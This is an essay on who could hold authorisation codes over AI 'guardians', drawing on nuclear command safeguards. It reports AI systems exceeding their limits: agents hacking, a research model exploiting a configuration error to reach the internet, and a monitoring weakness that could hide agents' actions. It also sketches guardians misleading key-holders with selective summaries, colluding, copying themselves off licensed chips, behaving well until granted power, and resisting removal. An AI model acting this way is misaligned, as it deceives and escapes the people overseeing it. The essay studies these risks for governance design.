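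A code is most useful when there is only one way to carry out an action. A warhead fits this well because nobody can detonate it by persuasion alone, and a locked machine for making DNA fits nearly as well. It is much harder to use a code to prevent someone from closing a region's airports, because a convincing bomb threat would also close them.

### What a key-holder would have to do

An outside key-holder for A, B and C would have to pass four tests:

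- understand what the guardians are asking for and why;
- answer before the six hours run out;
- resist persuasion by systems that may argue better than any person;
- enforce a refusal, so that the guardians do not simply act anyway.

The table gives a rough assessment of the main candidates.

| Key-holder | Understands | Answers in time | Resists persuasion | Enforces a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
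| One government | With expert help | Probably | Doubtful | Yes, for today's systems |
| Several states jointly | With expert help | Less likely | Better, if they judge separately | Yes, if they stay united |
| An international body | With its own experts | If staff are always on duty | Doubtful | Only through states |
| The developers | Better than most people | Probably | Doubtful | While they control the computers |
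| Another AI | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Only over what it controls |
| The guardians, with a split code | Yes | Yes | No outside judge | Only over the locked channel |

An imperfect key-holder can do more harm than good. An official might catch half of the guardians' wrongful requests and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the justified ones, making errors independently of the guardians. If two of three guardians must agree and they share a tenth of their errors, adding this official reduces wrongful actions from 0.12 to 0.06 per cent but raises failures to act from 1.1 to 6 per cent. In the pathogen example, failing to act on a true suspicion is 49 times as bad as acting on a false one, so the official is worth having only if fewer than about one suspicion in 4,000 is true.

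The result is very different if the guardians have aims of their own and ask to act on every suspicion, true or false. The same official is then worth having as long as fewer than about one in six suspicions are true. An outside key-holder mainly protects against guardians that people can't trust. If the guardians are honest but occasionally make mistakes, adding guardians or improving the evidence would usually help more.

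### Governments, alone and together

A government is the obvious candidate to hold the codes. In every case we know anything about, only the most senior political leaders can authorise nuclear use, as Slocombe (2006) notes in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons*. A government also has police, soldiers and the power to cut off electricity, so it would have some means of enforcing a refusal.

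Understanding the request would be harder. *Principals with Agency* (2022), an article on civilian control of the military, distinguishes civilians who choose to defer to officers from those who defer because they lack knowledge or power.

 

An official who approves a request because the evidence is convincing is choosing to defer, but an official who approves it because they can't understand the evidence isn't exercising control. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* finds a milder form of this problem in nuclear command, where the concessions presidents might make to military expertise leave civilian control precarious.

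A government could hire people who do understand. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts for a hypothetical American government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The board would have binding legal authority over decisions such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. A similar board could hold the guardians' code.

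It would also need the request quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The old delay would have used up the guardians' six hours, while the new one would have left more than five.

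Persuasion is harder to guard against, because the guardians would probably write the request. They could leave out the maintenance record for the air filters, or mention it in a way that made it look suspicious. The board could insist on seeing the original records, but there could be millions of them, and somebody would have to choose which ones it saw.

Governments have another weakness as key-holders, because the suspect laboratory might be their own. This has no close nuclear equivalent, since an American president deciding whether to release a launch code is considering a strike on another country. A government asked to let guardians disable its own secret laboratory would have strong reasons to refuse, and it could use the same code to send the guardians after its opponents.

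Dividing the code among several states would make that abuse harder. But if all had to consent, the state with the suspect laboratory could refuse, and the others might be slow to answer. If each of five states had a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified request in time, independently of the others, all five would approve it in time only 59 per cent of the time, while at least three would do so 99 per cent of the time. But states would probably resist a rule that let three others authorise action on their territory.

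Eisenhower faced this difficulty when he considered letting commanders fire nuclear air-defence weapons without a further order, which could have threatened allied territory. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) quotes notes of a 1958 meeting, according to which he "stressed the weakness of coalitions" and expected civil authorities to seek control.

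An international body with its own inspectors would be less tied to any one state. It could keep experts on duty and build experience that a head of government would never have. But it would depend on states for money, access to laboratories and any force it needed. If the guardians ignored its refusal, it would have to persuade governments to cut the guardians' power, and those governments might side with the guardians.

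### Developers and the pauses of 2026

People who think outside control is workable can point out that it already exists. AI developers own or rent the computers their models run on, and can stop training a model or withdraw it, as they did repeatedly in 2026.

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

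OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

These pauses are evidence that developers can enforce a refusal over current systems, even at some commercial cost. They are weaker evidence that developers would make good key-holders for guardians. The July and September pauses came after agents had done something their developer had not allowed, whereas a nuclear code stops the act beforehand. The pauses were also partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

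The decision to pause was also the developer's. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in early August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Developers have rivals and investors to consider. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic disagreeing in public about managing safety risks while both prepared for initial public offerings.

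Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer's control is as good as the developer believes. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this.

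If A, B and C came from three companies, each developer could switch off only its own guardian. Under a two-of-three rule, the other two could still act, so two developers would have to intervene to stop a wrongful action that all three guardians supported. Switching off one guardian would also leave two that must both agree. With the error rates used earlier and independent errors, the pair would fail to act on 9.75 per cent of real threats, compared with 0.7 per cent for all three.

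#### Locks in the chips

Developers or governments might keep their control for longer by building it into hardware. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests research into AI chips with built-in regulatory controls, mainly to verify international agreements. Engineers might design guardians' chips to run only with a signed licence that expires every day. The key-holder could then refuse permission by not signing a new licence, and would not have to identify every channel through which a guardian might act.

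This is closer to a PAL than a lock on the laboratory's power supply would be. It would fail if a guardian copied itself to ordinary chips or persuaded somebody to copy it. A key-holder could block one action only by shutting down the whole guardian, which would also end its protection against every other threat. A person planning a release could also attack the office that issued the licences.

#### Powers granted in stages

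Another way to preserve outside control is to give guardians power gradually. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes formal checkpoints at which developers must make a positive case that the next stage is safe, and a board that can refuse to approve it. Guardians might spend their first two years only advising people, then gain the power to seal a building for an hour, and later the power to close borders. The board could take months over each decision, since no pathogen would be about to escape.

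Good behaviour at one stage is limited evidence about the next, because a guardian that wanted to misuse control over borders would have a reason to behave well until it had that control. Before each stage, the board would also have to check that it could still take the new power back. Once guardians could prevent the board from meeting or its orders from reaching the computers, they could ignore the remaining checkpoints.

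### Another AI as the key-holder

An AI system could read the same records as A, B and C and answer within seconds. It might only be able to release or withhold the code, so it could not start a protective action on its own. That would make it less dangerous than a fourth full guardian, although it could still block necessary actions or demand something in return for its consent.

If the holder of the codes is much less capable than the guardians, they may fool it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, warn that an AI watching a more capable one may not understand the intention behind the other's actions or their consequences. They suggest keeping the difference in ability small and having several testers with more computing power examine each of the stronger system's decisions.

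They also point out that a summary can easily mislead. In their example, a less-informed version of an AI system checks whether a better-informed one has kept to its original values. A summary that omits any crucial fact can usually make a good decision sound terrible. Presumably it can also make a terrible decision sound good, which is the greater danger when guardians describe a laboratory to the system that holds their code.

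An AI that holds a key and is as capable as the guardians should be harder to fool, but it would in effect be another guardian whose consent is always needed.

### Splitting the code among the guardians

The guardians could also hold the code themselves, in pieces. In 1979, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this called secret sharing. It can enforce a two-of-three rule mathematically, so no single guardian can open the lock.

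In a small example, the code is 7. Whoever sets up the system picks another number at random, say 4, and uses the line

*y* = 7 + 4*x*.

A receives 11, the value of *y* when *x* is 1. B receives 15, the value when *x* is 2, and C receives 19, the value when *x* is 3. The code is the value of *y* when *x* is 0.

Any two guardians can find the code, because two points determine a straight line. A and C hold the points (1, 11) and (3, 19), so *y* rises by 4 for each step in *x*. Going back one step from A's 11 gives the code, 7. A alone has only one point, and a line can be drawn through that point to any possible code. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, so one share gives no information about the code. A rule that requires three of five shares uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

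Secret sharing enforces the count very well, but has several limits:

- Whoever creates the code knows all of it, and has to destroy that knowledge or remain a key-holder.
- Two guardians that put their shares together learn the code and can use it again, unless the lock changes it each time. Some newer methods let several holders sign an order jointly without ever assembling the full key.
- If two of the three shares are lost, nobody can open the lock.
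- The mathematics can't tell whether the guardians combined their shares because of good evidence, a shared error or collusion.

Designers can add an outside key-holder by dividing the code once more. They could set the lock to open on 12 and give officials the number 5. Any two guardians could work out 7, but they would need the officials' 5 to reach 12, and the officials could not open the lock with 5 alone. The old Soviet procedure was partly similar. Lewis and Tertrais cite Blair's account that the president and the defence minister had to send separate codes, which the chief of the General Staff combined with his own.

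That restores the veto, but the officials still have to pass the four tests. The guardians could also bypass the lock, whoever held the pieces.

### Who controls the key-holder?

People who don't fully trust A, B and C want an outside key-holder to check them, but that key-holder tends to need another to check it. If it is less capable than A, B and C, it needs help to understand their requests, and if the help comes from another AI, somebody has to make sure that AI is honest. If it is capable enough to manage alone, somebody has to restrain it. Philosophers call this a regress, because each answer raises the original question again.

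Nuclear states have the same problem and end it by political decision. In the United States, the chain stops at the President, whose order needs no one else's approval. France runs a second chain alongside the one that carries out the order. In most cases it includes gendarmes who report to the defence minister's personal office and help verify that the forces do what the president ordered. They check everyone below the president but have no authority to judge the president's decision.

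The chain can stop at a president because a president depends on other people. Voters can choose somebody else, a legislature can remove the president, and the government can't function unless thousands of people cooperate. These checks are too slow to stop a launch, but they limit what a president can do over the years. Guardians and their key-holder might likewise check each other in a circle, where developers could switch off guardians, courts could overrule developers, and voters could replace the governments that enforce court orders. The circle would last only as long as the guardians needed the people in it.

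### British submarines and the letters of last resort

British missile submarines are the main counterexample to the claim that nuclear safety needs an outside key-holder. In a normal launch, an order from the prime minister passes through a headquarters at Northwood, near London, and two officers on the submarine authenticate it. The captain and the executive officer then open a safe and take out the codes and the firing trigger. Because these are kept on board, the crew can reportedly fire without a code from ashore. Lewis and Tertrais quote a 2007 government statement that safeguards like PALs are "not relevant" to the submarines because so many people must act together.

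Each prime minister since 1972 has also written four letters of last resort, one for the commander of each submarine, in case an attack destroys the government. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the options have included:

- use the weapons;
- do not use them;
- make the most reasonable choice;
- place the submarine under allied command.

The first two options settle the question in advance. The third leaves it to the commander, who may have to decide with very little information and nobody to consult.

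Like British submarines, American submarines carried nuclear missiles for decades without a device that required an outside code. The American submarines received one only in about 1997. No crew in either navy has launched a nuclear weapon without authority, so an outside code is not the only thing that can keep armed crews under control.

Several other things restrain submarine crews. A launch needs the cooperation of many people, most of whom would regard an unauthorised one as mass murder. The navy selects and trains them, and they have families in the country they serve. They must return to port for food and repairs, and could expect prison if they had broken the rules. Crews also have few powers beyond the ability to launch, and can't rewrite their orders at headquarters or build more submarines.

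AI guardians have only partial equivalents of the checks on a submarine's crew. Requiring several guardians to agree resembles requiring many sailors to cooperate, but it gives less protection if the guardians share aims or can collude. Guardians would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, at least at first, which may be the closest equivalent to a submarine's need for a port. That dependence would weaken if they came to control power stations and factories. Selection and training would have to make guardians reliable, as they do sailors, but people have far more experience judging one another's motives than an AI system's.

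Even carefully selected people sometimes take a broad view of their authority. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force in the 1950s, argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and later believed he had gained that authority in practice. In 1957, according to Feaver and Geers, he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Unlike his 1950 argument, this did not depend on Washington having been destroyed.

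Feaver and Geers point out that advance authority removes the protection of a lock. A commander who may have to act when nobody else can be reached must already hold everything needed to give a genuine launch order, and so could give an unauthorised one that looks genuine to the people below. The same would be true of guardians that held an emergency code. Taking the authority back once communications return is simple in theory, but Feaver and Geers think it would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

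### Institutions that need no outside authority

*AGI and Lock-in* offers a more ambitious reason to think guardians could manage without an outside key-holder. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. One of their example goals is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is close to the guardians' purpose.

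The institution would store its original goals as digital minds, with many copies in different places and error correction to keep them intact. In difficult cases, it could start fresh copies, give them the facts in different orders and have them discuss the answer. It would often reset working AI systems to a tested state. Other systems would supervise them, test them in simulated emergencies and examine their internal computations for signs that their goals had changed.

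Finnveden and colleagues compare some of this redundancy to the two operators needed to launch nuclear weapons. They say such redundancy easily removes uncorrelated errors, but fresh copies of one mind would still share that mind's original errors.

If all this worked, A, B and C could enforce their agreement rule on one another without anyone else holding a code. People would first have to solve the problem of giving AI systems the intended goals, which Finnveden and colleagues think is probably possible with enough time and effort. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Their main claim is only that this is feasible.

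If AI guardians were stable enough to make an outside key-holder unnecessary, their mistakes would be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues warn that such institutions could be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's whole future, if their values were badly chosen and inflexible. For example, guardians that permanently treated every laboratory with dangerous viruses as a threat might stop the research needed for vaccines, and nobody could correct them.

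There might also be no clear moment to object. An institution that starts out stable enough to last a few decades could use that time to make itself more durable. People who accepted guardians for 20 years might find them a little harder to remove each year.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting. Guardians might have to shut down unless a public vote renewed their powers every ten years. Voters would be the outside key-holder, with months to consider the guardians' record instead of six hours to consider a laboratory. But if the guardians had become strong enough to ignore the result, only the goals their designers gave them would make them obey it.
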